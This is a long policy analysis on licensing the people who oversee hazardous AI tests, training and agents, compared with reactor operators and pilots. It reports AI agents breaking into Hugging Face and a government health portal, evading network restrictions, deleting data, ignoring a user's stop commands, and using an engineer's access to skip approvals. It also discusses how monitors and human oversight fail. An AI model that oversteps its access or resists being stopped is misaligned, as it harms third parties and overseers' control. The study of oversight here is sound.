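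The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) currently reviews medical AI as a device. One paper argues that this works best for a product from one manufacturer that does one narrow task, such as identifying high-risk spots on a lung scan. A generative model can interpret laboratory results, suggest antibiotic doses and answer patients' questions. One company may build it, another may adapt it and a third may add software, so it is unclear who is accountable.

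Under the proposal, an AI system would first take its own version of the national board examinations, covering defined skills. It would then work under supervision at an accredited health system, in something like a doctor's residency. Its license would specify the functions it could perform, the patients it could help treat and how much independence it would have. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow, and could withdraw permission or turn the system off if its results were poor.

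The system would retake updated tests every year. A board would handle complaints and could put the system on probation, demand changes, or suspend or revoke the license. The public could look up systems that had been disciplined. Under the proposal, there would ideally be a new federal board, but the FDA could also have a role in testing products before sale, and state medical boards in discipline.

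This plan would be a useful addition to device approval. Most software never has to complete a supervised trial period in a real hospital before working more independently. The plan's limits on scope resemble a pilot's type rating. Local permission also reduces the problem of copies, because one hospital can stop using a model without a national suspension that would affect every hospital.

The comparison is weakest on discipline. When a doctor loses a license and with it a career, other doctors notice, but a model has no career to lose. Its developer would lose sales, so the penalty would work by changing the developer's behavior, as product regulation already does. The proposed liability rules reflect this. The developer would be liable when the system has more independence, as with lower-risk tasks. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk tasks or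 under a restricted license. Elish's warning applies to that clinician, who could be legally responsible for a recommendation they had no realistic way to check.

The annual test might also come too late. A human doctor changes slowly, but a developer may replace a model within months, and the new version may have different weaknesses. The license would have to name a version and lapse when the developer replaced that version. A reactor operator's license is similarly limited to the reactors it names.

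### How well an AI system fits the role

An agent with tools resembles an operator in some ways more closely than any person in AI does. It acts directly on the hazard while the system is running. An examiner can test it more thoroughly than a human candidate, although a model that detects a test might behave differently at work. A regulator could revoke its permission, though this wouldn't stop copies that people had already downloaded.

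The agent lacks the operator's authority to stop the operation. An agent can refuse a task, and a well-designed one should. But a regulator gives a pilot or a reactor operator this authority partly so that somebody independent of the machine can act when the machine goes wrong. An AI system's own authority to stop is not much use when the system itself has gone wrong. Claude Mythos 5 could have abandoned its attack during testing, but didn't. Someone else has to be able to stop the agent, and that person has part of the operator's role even if the agent has the rest.

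The same question now arises in AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. If this is right, the engineers Sharma would license are handing Claude some of the work they would be licensed to do.

The figure needs some caution because Anthropic chose the definition, used its own models to rate the work, and has an interest in a high number as a company that sells AI. People also still supervised the work that Claude "leads". And the figure measures the share of the work, not its importance. Claude might lead many routine experiments while people make the few decisions that determine what a new model can do. But even if the true share is half of what Anthropic reports, the rise in six months was very fast.

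If Claude does the work of a reactor operator, the people who assign its tasks and can stop it are in the senior operator's position. Unlike them, a senior operator directs a few colleagues who work at human speed in the same room, and can ask any of them what they are about to do.

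## Whether one person can see trouble and stop an AI system in time

Licensing the person who oversees an AI system is useful only if that person can notice trouble, has enough time to act, and can act without waiting for a manager. Pilots and reactor operators usually meet these conditions, though some well-known accidents happened when they didn't. For AI, the evidence is mixed. People who check an agent's work miss many of its mistakes, and some agents cause damage within seconds. But in the most serious incident of 2026, OpenAI's staff had days to act.

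### What the instruments show

The instruments in a reactor control room and an airliner cockpit measure quantities that engineers chose because they indicate danger. Reactor operators can see the power level and the pressure, temperature and level of the cooling water. Pilots can see their airspeed and altitude, and a warning sounds when the wings are close to losing lift. Engineers have worked out safe limits for most of these, so an operator or pilot can tell that something is wrong before knowing why.

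Control-room and cockpit instruments can mislead people. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators couldn't silence the unimportant ones. On Air France Flight 447, the stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the aircraft's computers rejected the readings. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

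People who oversee AI agents mostly rely on a trace, a written record of the agent's steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. In one pizza order, the agent had added three items to the cart, according to the trace. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in much the same way.

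Companies also have security alarms, but they built these mainly to catch outside attackers. The June 27 alert at OpenAI came from a tool that detected a program probing the network for openings, and staff then had to work out that the program came from their own test. Other signs set off no alarm that anyone acted on. According to OpenAI, an agent posted the first request on the improvised message board on May 12, and an internal team noticed this kind of activity about two weeks later.

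*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must pick out the cues that matter. People can miss a cue because the display is badly designed, the cue appears too briefly, or they lack attention, motivation or training. These causes explain some of OpenAI's trouble but not the decision on June 27, when the on-call staff found the cue and still let the test continue. A better display wouldn't have changed that decision unless it showed what the activity meant.

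### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. On July 19 a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating it on July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognized two that it had already replaced. OpenAI learned that it was responsible a week after the attack ended, and it might have taken longer if Hugging Face hadn't announced the break-in.

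The delay was much longer in Australia. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents the government gave parliament. The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, late morning on June 18 in San Francisco. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, up to 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

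Services Australia didn't notice the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why its systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

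Scale partly explains these delays. A reactor operator watches one plant, but nobody can watch billions of runs, so software has to choose what a person sees. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on having its models help search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. By then it had notified more than 100 organizations. A licensed supervisor at OpenAI in June would have depended on the same software, and would not have learned about the Medicare break-in any sooner unless the software had flagged it.

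### What people miss when a machine does the work

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job takes away the practice a person needs to take over when the automation fails. She also noted that even a motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. And if a computer is used because it makes decisions better and faster than people do, its human supervisor can't check those decisions as it makes them.

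Air France Flight 447 illustrates the first of these points. The crew had passed demanding examinations, and the airline and the regulator had judged them competent, but they had had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. A Tesla driver's case illustrates the problem with attention. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, recount that he had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his fatal trip the system was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual warnings and six audible ones.

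Recent experiments have found similar lapses in people who supervise AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had an error that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

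Participants readily spotted the errors that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a hidden error in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

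The results also suggest that a licensed supervisor would need to know the work more than the tool. People who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. However, there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. The effect of a warning also seemed to wear off quickly. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

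A better display may not solve the problem of missed errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, and tested it on 12 people. They measured its effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples. Participants found errors faster with the new display (g = -0.65), but they were barely more accurate (g = 0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). These estimates are imprecise because the sample was so small. In earlier rounds of the study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

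Larger experiments have studied how people use AI advice, a simpler task than supervising an agent. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles whose intuitive answer is often wrong. They secretly set a chatbot to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. In an experiment with 359 people, participants followed the chatbot's correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Their accuracy fell to about 31 percent when the advice was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. People who enjoy thinking hard and those who scored higher on solving unfamiliar problems resisted wrong advice more often.

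*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment that let participants decline to answer and deliberately used a model that was usually wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives the figures. Participants said they didn't know 44 percent of the time without AI and 3 percent of the time with it. Their accuracy fell from 27 percent to 9 percent. When participants were paid for correct answers, those with AI said they didn't know 8 percent of the time and got 16 percent right.

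This last result matters because an operator sometimes has to say "I don't know what this is" and stop the run. OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends on operators doing this, and someone who settles too quickly on a plausible explanation will let the run continue.

None of these experiments tested trained staff overseeing something dangerous. Most participants had little to lose and no instruction in how to check an AI system, so professionals would probably do better. But training doesn't guarantee success, as the Air France crew shows. It is plausible that a supervisor who had passed an exam would catch more errors, but no published trial seems to have compared trained and untrained supervisors of AI agents.

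### How much time a person has

A person who notices a problem may still be too late. At the software company PocketOS, a coding agent working on a routine task deleted the live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for any supervisor to stop it.

Wang and colleagues collected 695 published incidents in which AI systems failed the people using or encountering them. In 152, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, the problem was visible but there was no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of those the AI system was working largely on its own. In 42, someone tried to stop the system or hand control back to a person and failed. An incident could belong to more than one group. The counts cover only what journalists and others reported, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is.

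In one failed attempt, a director of alignment at Meta saw an agent start deleting the emails in her inbox and had the authority to stop it, but it kept going despite her repeated commands from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts it down automatically, within seconds, when certain readings cross a limit, so engineers don't rely on people for the fastest emergencies. Designers in several countries also follow a rule of thumb that no accident should need an operator's action in its first 30 minutes. Operators mostly deal with problems that develop more slowly, and they can shut the reactor down by hand if the automatic system fails or they see trouble coming.

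The Hugging Face attack was slow enough for a person to intervene. The agents regained internet access early on July 8, after OpenAI rebuilt the service they had disabled. They first got confidential information out of Hugging Face's systems on July 11, more than three days later. By comparison, the crew of Flight 447 had a little over four minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the aircraft hitting the sea.

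OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and then gives them 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A response within an hour would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, might have been slightly too late in the Medicare case, where the agent got in within about an hour, and would have been useless at PocketOS.

Stopping an AI system can also be slow. OpenAI ended the test on July 20 but didn't stop all training and use of the model mainly responsible until July 25. It found and shut down one more version from the same family on July 29. A control room operator can shut down a reactor with one or a few switches, although the fuel still needs cooling afterward. The company-wide tools that OpenAI is building would bring its staff closer to having that kind of control.

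*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervising agents while they run, mainly because reviewing finished work doesn't reliably catch their errors and no test before release can cover everything a flexible agent might do. This is a good argument for having someone on watch during runs that last hours or days. For actions that take seconds, the person has to decide beforehand what the agent may do without asking.

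### Who may stop a run

Under an industry standard that the NRC has long accepted, the operator at the controls of a US reactor has the authority to shut it down if they judge that its safety is in jeopardy. A senior operator can also order a shutdown without first consulting the plant's managers. Departing from the plant's license is a separate power, and a more senior manager may make that decision. Restarting the reactor usually requires management's agreement.

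The nearest published rule in AI is also OpenAI's. After the most severe alerts, which can go out at any hour, the staff who are paged may end the experiments themselves. This gives particular people on shift a power much like a reactor operator's, but narrower, because a reactor operator can act on a hunch without waiting for an alert. The rule is also company policy, so OpenAI can change it. When OpenAI published it, the company hadn't yet settled who could make the larger decisions.

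Before the Hugging Face attack, it was less clear who could decide to stop a test. OpenAI writes that on June 27 its on-call staff "advised" that stopping the test wasn't required, which leaves open who would have decided if they had advised stopping it.

OpenAI has not said who ordered the shutdowns in July. It describes a company-wide response, with teams reporting regularly to executives. A group of its safety leaders makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight, but OpenAI doesn't say that either gave the order. Anthropic also paused work in 2026, including its external cyber tests. Neither company appears to have named an individual who ordered a pause. Management seems to have made these decisions, with no equivalent of a shift supervisor ending a run. That process is reasonable for suspending a whole research program for weeks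 but poorly suited to stopping one test at night.

People outside the company also need a warning, and OpenAI was slow to give one even after its security team had seen the trouble. The team had recorded the Medicare break-in by August 12, but the company didn't tell Services Australia until September 10, 29 days later. It wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the agency's staff found the message almost 36 hours later. Services Australia took the portal offline on September 15, 88 days after the break-in. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to notify people even with partial information. A US reactor company has to notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency.

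An individual's authority to stop a run also means little if they can be fired for using it. Federal law prohibits nuclear employers from punishing a worker who raises a safety concern, or who refuses to do something that would violate nuclear safety law after pointing out the problem. California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, protects staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger, but it doesn't give them a right to halt the work. A separate California law protects employees who refuse to break the law, but continuing a risky test usually isn't illegal. An engineer who ended an expensive run over a false alarm would therefore mostly depend on the employer's goodwill. A license like the one Sharma proposes could help if its rules made it a violation to continue a risky run.

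An AI agent can also end up using a person's authority. Wang and colleagues describe a December 2025 case in which Amazon's Kiro coding agent was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access, which let it skip the two-person approval normally required for production changes. The agent took one of the company's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. An NRC license isn't transferable, and a company could apply the same principle by never letting an agent use a person's right to approve changes.

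### How the evidence affects each position

The attack on Hugging Face most strengthens the case for licensing evaluators. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the attack began, and the attack took days to develop. A test director with clear authority to stop the test could have prevented it. The July 5 response is weaker evidence for a license, because the responders faced behavior that no examination could yet have covered.

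Training engineers are less able to see trouble and stop it in time. There is evidence that training can be hazardous, since OpenAI's agents were already trying to get around their network restrictions during training runs in May, including one whose task was only to fill in a spreadsheet. But the engineers' graphs aren't designed to show a break-in, so a license for training runs would do more good if it covered the people who monitor the agents' activity and security alerts.

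The evidence on people who supervise AI in ordinary use is mostly discouraging. Participants in these experiments often confidently accepted bad work, and a license wouldn't give anyone time to prevent a nine-second deletion. The one encouraging result, from a study with small groups, is that better programmers caught more of the hidden errors. This favors adding an AI qualification to an existing professional license, such as a doctor's, over creating a general license to run agents.

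The fastest failures happen too quickly for any person to stop. A worker who gets a stream of approval requests, or learns of an action only after it has finished, is in the position Elish warned about. But people at Hugging Face had both a warning and time to act, so speed doesn't rule out a human operator in every case. Giving the license to an AI system would gain little. Automated monitors may well catch what people miss, but a monitor that ends tests by itself would be more like a reactor's protection system than an operator.

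The Medicare case strengthens the argument for licensing companies, because the longest delays came from how OpenAI searched its records and when it chose to tell others. A licensed individual could have shortened the 29 days between the record and the email only if that person had a personal duty to report outside the company and was protected for doing so.

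## Whether licensing individuals has made hazardous work safer

Someone with enough time and authority to stop a dangerous system may still make the wrong decision. A license is supposed to make that less likely, but it is hard to say by how much. The United States has licensed pilots since the 1920s and reactor operators since the 1950s, so there are no unlicensed airline captains or power-reactor operators to compare them with. The evidence comes from changes in licensing requirements, other licensed occupations and an unsuccessful attempt to license software engineers.

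### Three Mile Island

All four operators in the control room at Three Mile Island when the accident began in March 1979 held NRC licenses. The Kemeny Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that the plant's training program met the NRC's standards and that its candidates had scored above the national average on the agency's examinations. The commission still concluded that the training hadn't prepared the operators for the accident.

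The licensing examination was partly to blame for the operators' errors at Three Mile Island. Candidates could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass if their average was high enough. The operators had also practiced on a simulator at the manufacturer's training center in Virginia, but it couldn't reproduce what they saw on the morning of the accident, when the pressure of the cooling water fell while the water level in one tank rose. They trusted the level and thought the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake after the same kind of valve stuck open, but nobody had warned the crew at Three Mile Island.

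A licensed person can be unprepared for the emergency that matters most. Licensing may still have done some good, because unlicensed operators might have done worse.

The NRC tightened its requirements within a year of the Three Mile Island accident. According to its *Chronology of Significant Events in Operator Licensing Since Three Mile Island*, a March 1980 letter raised the passing grade to 80 percent, added questions on heat transfer and fluid flow, and set new experience requirements. The agency added a simulator test to the examination the following year, but it later acknowledged that few plants had a simulator modeled on their own control room before 1987. That year it rewrote Part 55 to require operating tests on a simulator that the plant's owner had certified to the NRC or that the NRC had approved, and it began testing how well operators worked as a team.

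Much of the change came from the industry itself. After the accident, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began accrediting plants' training programs. When the NRC proposed its own training rule in 1984, INPO's president objected that it would "end the march to excellence", according to the NRC's *Training and Qualification*. The NRC agreed to delay the rule while the companies improved their programs. By September 1985 INPO had set up a national academy to run the accreditation, and within another five months it had accredited 131 programs at 31 sites. It threatened to name companies that missed its deadlines. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that voluntary guidance didn't satisfy Congress's law on training. The NRC's 1993 rule made the programs mandatory but left INPO's accreditation in place.

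Unplanned automatic shutdowns at US reactors fell from several per reactor per year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The Union of Concerned Scientists often criticizes the nuclear industry, but its *Nuclear Worker Training* credits the training rules with improving safety.

Licensing can't explain this improvement by itself, because the people at the controls already held licenses when it began. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to the readings without first diagnosing the cause. Companies began sharing incident reports, and the NRC required better instruments and stationed inspectors at every plant. The new training programs covered many workers who needed no license. Every plant made these changes at roughly the same time, so there are no unchanged plants to compare them with.

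The license did make one of the changes easier. The NRC could raise the standard for every reactor operator in the country with a letter, because none could work without its permission. No agency has that power over the people who run hazardous AI tests.

### The 1,500-hour rule

In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The crew had let the airspeed fall too low. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the captain pulled back on it when he should have lowered the nose. AIN's *NTSB* (2010) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, primarily blamed the pilots.

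The Government Accountability Office's *Initial Pilot Training* (2011) reported that the six most recent fatal US airline accidents had all happened at regional carriers, and that investigators had cited pilot performance as a potential factor in four of them. Congress responded to the Colgan crash with a 2010 law that requires every airline first officer to hold the airline transport certificate that captains already needed, which normally takes 1,500 flight hours. Previously a first officer needed only a commercial certificate, which takes about 250. The main exception is a restricted certificate, which requires 750 hours for military pilots, 1,000 for graduates of approved four-year aviation programs, and 1,250 for graduates of two-year programs, according to AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025).

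The rule would not have kept either Colgan pilot out of the cockpit. According to the NTSB, the captain had 3,379 hours and held the airline transport certificate, and the first officer had 2,244 hours. When Colgan hired her, she had 1,470 hours, 30 short of the 1,500 the rule requires.

The captain's training record was a better warning than his flight hours. He had failed four FAA flight tests on the first attempt before passing them, and he had failed a recurrent check at Colgan in 2006. When he applied to the airline, he disclosed only one of his three FAA failures up to that point. The NTSB found that the airline should have singled him out for remedial training, and that neither pilot had adequate training for an unexpected stall, according to Plane & Pilot's *Analyzing Pilot Performance*.

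The crew also did not use all the training they had. NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) concludes that the captain's departures from procedure, and the first officer's failure to challenge them, were inconsistent with the teamwork training both had received.

More hours can also build the wrong habits. As an instructor, the first officer had taught or performed between 600 and 1,000 recoveries from approaching stalls in a light trainer. In that airplane she would have raised the flaps herself while demonstrating the recovery, but Colgan taught first officers to wait for the flying pilot's command. During the accident she told the captain that she had put the flaps up. Habit may not have been why she did it, but another few hundred hours in the trainer seem unlikely to have helped.

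The FAA (2013) estimated that the 1,500-hour requirement would cost $6.4 billion over 20 years and listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits" beside that figure. It found no quantifiable relationship between the 1,500 hours and accidents. But it had little to compare, because every captain already had 1,500 hours, and so did the first officers in most of the accidents. The accident data therefore couldn't show whether the hours matter.

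The FAA was more optimistic about a new course covering stalls, high-altitude flying and working in a crew. It identified 58 accidents between 2001 and 2010 that were partly due to pilots' qualifications, and estimated how likely the training would have been to prevent each one. On this basis it valued the benefits of its training requirements at about $577 million, against costs of $313 million. These figures are a forecast that depends on the agency's judgment about each accident.

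Studies of airline training offer more direct evidence on hours. In *Pilot source study*, Smith, Bjerke and colleagues analyzed the records of 2,156 pilots hired by six regional airlines between 2005 and 2009, counting how many failed to complete initial training and how many needed extra sessions. Flight instructors were among those who did best. After the rule had taken effect, Smith, Smith and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis in *Pilot Source Study 2018* with 9,776 records from five airlines. Pilots with 1,500 or fewer hours did better than those with more, and so did pilots with good college grades, recent degrees and fewer failed FAA tests. Pilots hired after the rule had more hours than earlier hires, but they were more likely to need extra training and less likely to finish.

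These results do not show that flying more makes pilots worse. Someone who reaches an airline with 4,000 hours may have left school long ago, or airlines may have turned them down several times. Airlines also had a smaller pool to hire from after the rule, so they may have accepted weaker candidates. The researchers measured success in training, not accidents, and several worked at universities that train pilots and benefit when a degree counts for more than hours. Still, their results give little support to the idea that 1,500 hours is a good test of competence.

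Supporters of the rule point to the accident record. After Colgan, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person until January 2025, when an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet over Washington. But fatal accidents were already becoming rarer before the rule. The 2010 law also led to stricter limits on pilots' working hours and new safety management programs at airlines. European airlines hire first officers with around 200 hours and also have a very low fatal accident rate.

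The 2019 crash of an Atlas Air freighter near Houston suggests that the law's less famous provisions might have mattered more. All three people aboard died after the first officer reacted wrongly to an accidental change in the autopilot's mode. He had about 5,000 flight hours, but he had concealed from Atlas a history of failed training at earlier airlines. The 2010 law had ordered the FAA to build a database of pilots' records that would have exposed this history, but the agency hadn't finished it. The NTSB listed the delay as a contributing factor.

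The argument over hours is partly about money, because a larger supply of qualified pilots lowers both airlines' costs and pilots' pay. When Republic Airways asked the FAA in 2022 to let graduates of its own academy start with fewer hours, the association of regional airlines supported the request and pilot groups opposed it (Werfelman 2022, *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?*). The FAA refused the request.

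### Why the license's own effect is hard to isolate

Licensing arrived in both industries together with other measures that plausibly prevent accidents. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required pilots to have licenses, and it also required the government to inspect aircraft, write traffic rules and investigate crashes. In nuclear power, the government licensed both operators and reactors from the start. If accidents became rarer afterward, any of these measures could be the reason, and their effects probably depend on one another. An operator's examination is more useful when there are agreed procedures to test, and a pilot's type rating is more useful when the FAA has approved the type.

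The NRC's new general licenses won't settle whether licensing individuals makes work safer either, because the plants that qualify will be harder for an operator to damage. A good safety record at those plants could come from their design rather than from the lighter rules.

This confound prevents both critics and supporters of AI licensing from showing how much personal licenses contributed to safety in aviation and nuclear power. A legislature that licensed AI test directors now would be doing so without approved models, standard procedures or compulsory incident reports. Neither industry has tried licensing individuals without those measures, so their records are weak evidence that it would work.

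### Licenses in other occupations

Economists can often isolate the effect of licensing because US states license different occupations and began doing so at different times, which lets them compare places that had a requirement with places that didn't. They have many cases to study, since almost one in four US jobs now requires a license, according to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022).

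Some of the best evidence for licensing comes from midwifery. States and cities began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Mark Anderson and three other economists used these differences in timing to estimate that requiring a license cut mothers' deaths in childbirth by roughly 7 percent. Many midwives then had little training, and a basic standard of hygiene could save lives.

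Results for modern occupations are less encouraging. The Obama White House reviewed the research in 2015 and concluded that most studies hadn't found that licensing improved quality or safety, though it noted that quality is hard to measure. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied a large online platform for home repairs. Where states had stricter licensing rules, prices were higher and fewer professionals competed for each job, but customers were no more satisfied. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing raises wages by about 15 percent, cuts employment by a little under 30 percent, and makes consumers value the work more highly, by enough to offset most of the higher price.

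None of these studies covers rare disasters. A homeowner can judge a paint job and leave a bad review, but a passenger can't tell that a pilot would mishandle a stall. Satisfaction scores would also not show the benefit of a license that prevented one catastrophe in 20 years. Midwifery is a closer parallel because a midwife's mistake could kill someone who had no way to judge the midwife's skill beforehand.

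Licensing midwives probably saved lives because people already knew which precautions worked and many midwives weren't taking them. This suggests that an AI license would be most useful for work where people skip known precautions, as has happened in hazardous AI tests. Evaluators can check whether a supposedly sealed machine can reach the internet, but in 2026 some evaluators didn't.

Few people know how to run a dangerous test of an advanced model, and a licensing requirement that kept some of them out could also leave more tests to unqualified staff or leave dangers undiscovered. The NRC proposed a similar barrier in December 1988, when it sought to require an engineering degree for every senior operator. It withdrew the proposal eight months later.

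### Software engineers

In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists, opposed licensing as "premature" and thought it unlikely to solve the problems of software quality and reliability.

The council that writes licensing examinations for US engineers introduced a software examination in 2013. Only 81 people took it in five sittings, and the council discontinued it in April 2019. Hadley attributes the failure to a lack of interest outside Texas, broad exemptions within Texas and weak enforcement, and concludes that the prospects for licensing AI developers are poor.

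This history is better evidence about demand than about safety. Most programmers could do the same work for the same employer without the license, so they had little reason to take a demanding exam. Few people would study for an airline transport certificate if airlines could hire captains without one. With so few candidates, nobody could have measured whether licensed engineers wrote safer software. Likewise, a voluntary AI credential, or a compulsory one that exempted most employers, would probably attract almost nobody.

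The ACM's objection is harder to answer. If a profession doesn't know how to produce reliable work, its examination will test something else, as the NRC's did before Three Mile Island. The objection applies more to engineers who train the largest models than to people who run tests, because testers' work includes tasks with known right answers.

Hadley also doubts that individuals have enough influence inside companies. She argues that commercial pressure limits what a developer can do and that AI incidents can rarely be traced to one person. She gives higher priority to audits before release and accountability afterward. She cites an experiment in which reading the ACM's code of ethics did not affect how students and professionals responded to 11 ethical problems in software. The participants had nothing to lose by ignoring the code, but a license holder could lose the license.

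### Whether the threat of losing a license works

A license may change behavior even if the examination adds little to competence. Someone who can lose the right to work anywhere in the field has a reason to be careful whatever their employer wants, and can cite that risk to a manager who wants to cut corners. Sharma relies on this argument in her proposal for AI engineers.

The FAA can act quickly against individual pilots, even when no one has been hurt. In October 2009 two Northwest Airlines pilots lost contact with air traffic control for more than an hour and flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis while looking at their laptops. They landed safely, but the FAA revoked their certificates within a week, and under a later settlement they could not apply for new ones until ten months after the flight. Northwest could have fired them, but only the FAA could keep them from flying for another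 airline.

The threat of losing a license doesn't always prevent misconduct. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Both the operators and their shift supervisors were licensed. The agency fined the company $1.25 million and proposed much smaller fines for individual operators. When a whole shift tolerates misconduct, nobody on it is likely to report it.

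Enforcement also mostly catches misconduct rather than weak skills. Before the crash, neither Colgan pilot had a record of FAA enforcement action, and the captain's repeated failures were not violations. Similarly, a license could help a regulator punish an AI test director who ignored an alert, but it would do less about one who was bad at reading alerts.

The NRC found later in 1987 that threatening people's licenses can backfire. Its new version of Part 55 required operators to pass an NRC requalification examination to renew their licenses, and the agency planned to test about a fifth of them each year. The examination overemphasized theory and memorization, and by September highly experienced operators were resigning or transferring to avoid it. The NRC suspended the examinations because losing those operators might make the plants less safe.

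A revised examination used more practical tasks, but a 1991 NRC study still found undue stress among operators. The study attributed it to frequent changes to the program, inconsistent examiners and the way the simulator test graded individuals on critical tasks. The NRC began grading whole crews on the simulator, and in 1994 it stopped requiring every operator to pass an NRC examination for renewal. The agency with the most experience of examining operators thus chose to rely less on its own repeated tests of individuals and more on inspecting the companies' requalification programs. Operators still had to requalify through their employers and could still lose their licenses.

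An applicant can also challenge the examiners. In 2012 a candidate contested the simulator test grade that had led the NRC to deny them a senior operator license. The agency's licensing board ruled for the candidate in March 2014, and a review team later recommended 23 changes to the program. An AI regulator would also need to defend its grading against such challenges, which would be difficult if experts disagreed about the right answers.

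Some personal penalties don't require a license. In 2005 the NRC ordered an engineer at Davis-Besse out of the nuclear industry for five years, accusing him of helping to conceal information about corrosion that had eaten a large hole in the top of the reactor vessel. A legislature could give an AI regulator the same power to ban people for deliberate misconduct, without examining anyone first. This would deter lying to a regulator, but it wouldn't stop an incompetent person from starting a dangerous test.

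The power to refuse is the hardest benefit to measure. A captain who declines to take off in bad weather may prevent an accident, but no accident database records it. Pilots do refuse flights, and the law supports them when they do, but their employers can still put pressure on them. In 2016 a Delta Air Lines first officer gave executives a report on safety problems. Delta sent her for a psychiatric evaluation, and a doctor it had hired diagnosed bipolar disorder, which grounded her. Other doctors disagreed, and she eventually returned to flying. In 2020 an administrative judge ruled that Delta had retaliated against her and awarded her $500,000.

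Her certificate didn't protect her during the dispute, and its medical standard gave the airline a way to ground her. The whistleblower law for airline workers allowed her to win. An AI license meant to help people refuse dangerous work would need a similar law, and should not let an employer's own doctor or examiner decide whether the holder is fit to work.

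## What an examination for AI practitioners could test

The operators at Three Mile Island had passed the NRC's examination, but it hadn't tested whether they could recognize the accident they faced. An examination for AI work could have the same gap, and its writers would know less about what usually goes wrong. The NRC's current method is a useful model because it bases the questions on the job.

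### How the NRC decides what to test

The method is called a systems approach to training, and the Code of Federal Regulations defines it in five parts. The company analyzes the job, uses the analysis to set objectives for what a trained person can do, designs training around them, tests whether trainees have mastered them, and revises the training based on how people perform at work. The examination draws on these objectives and on the plant's safety analysis, manuals and reports of past incidents. Power companies may write the examination themselves, but the NRC has to approve it before anyone takes it.

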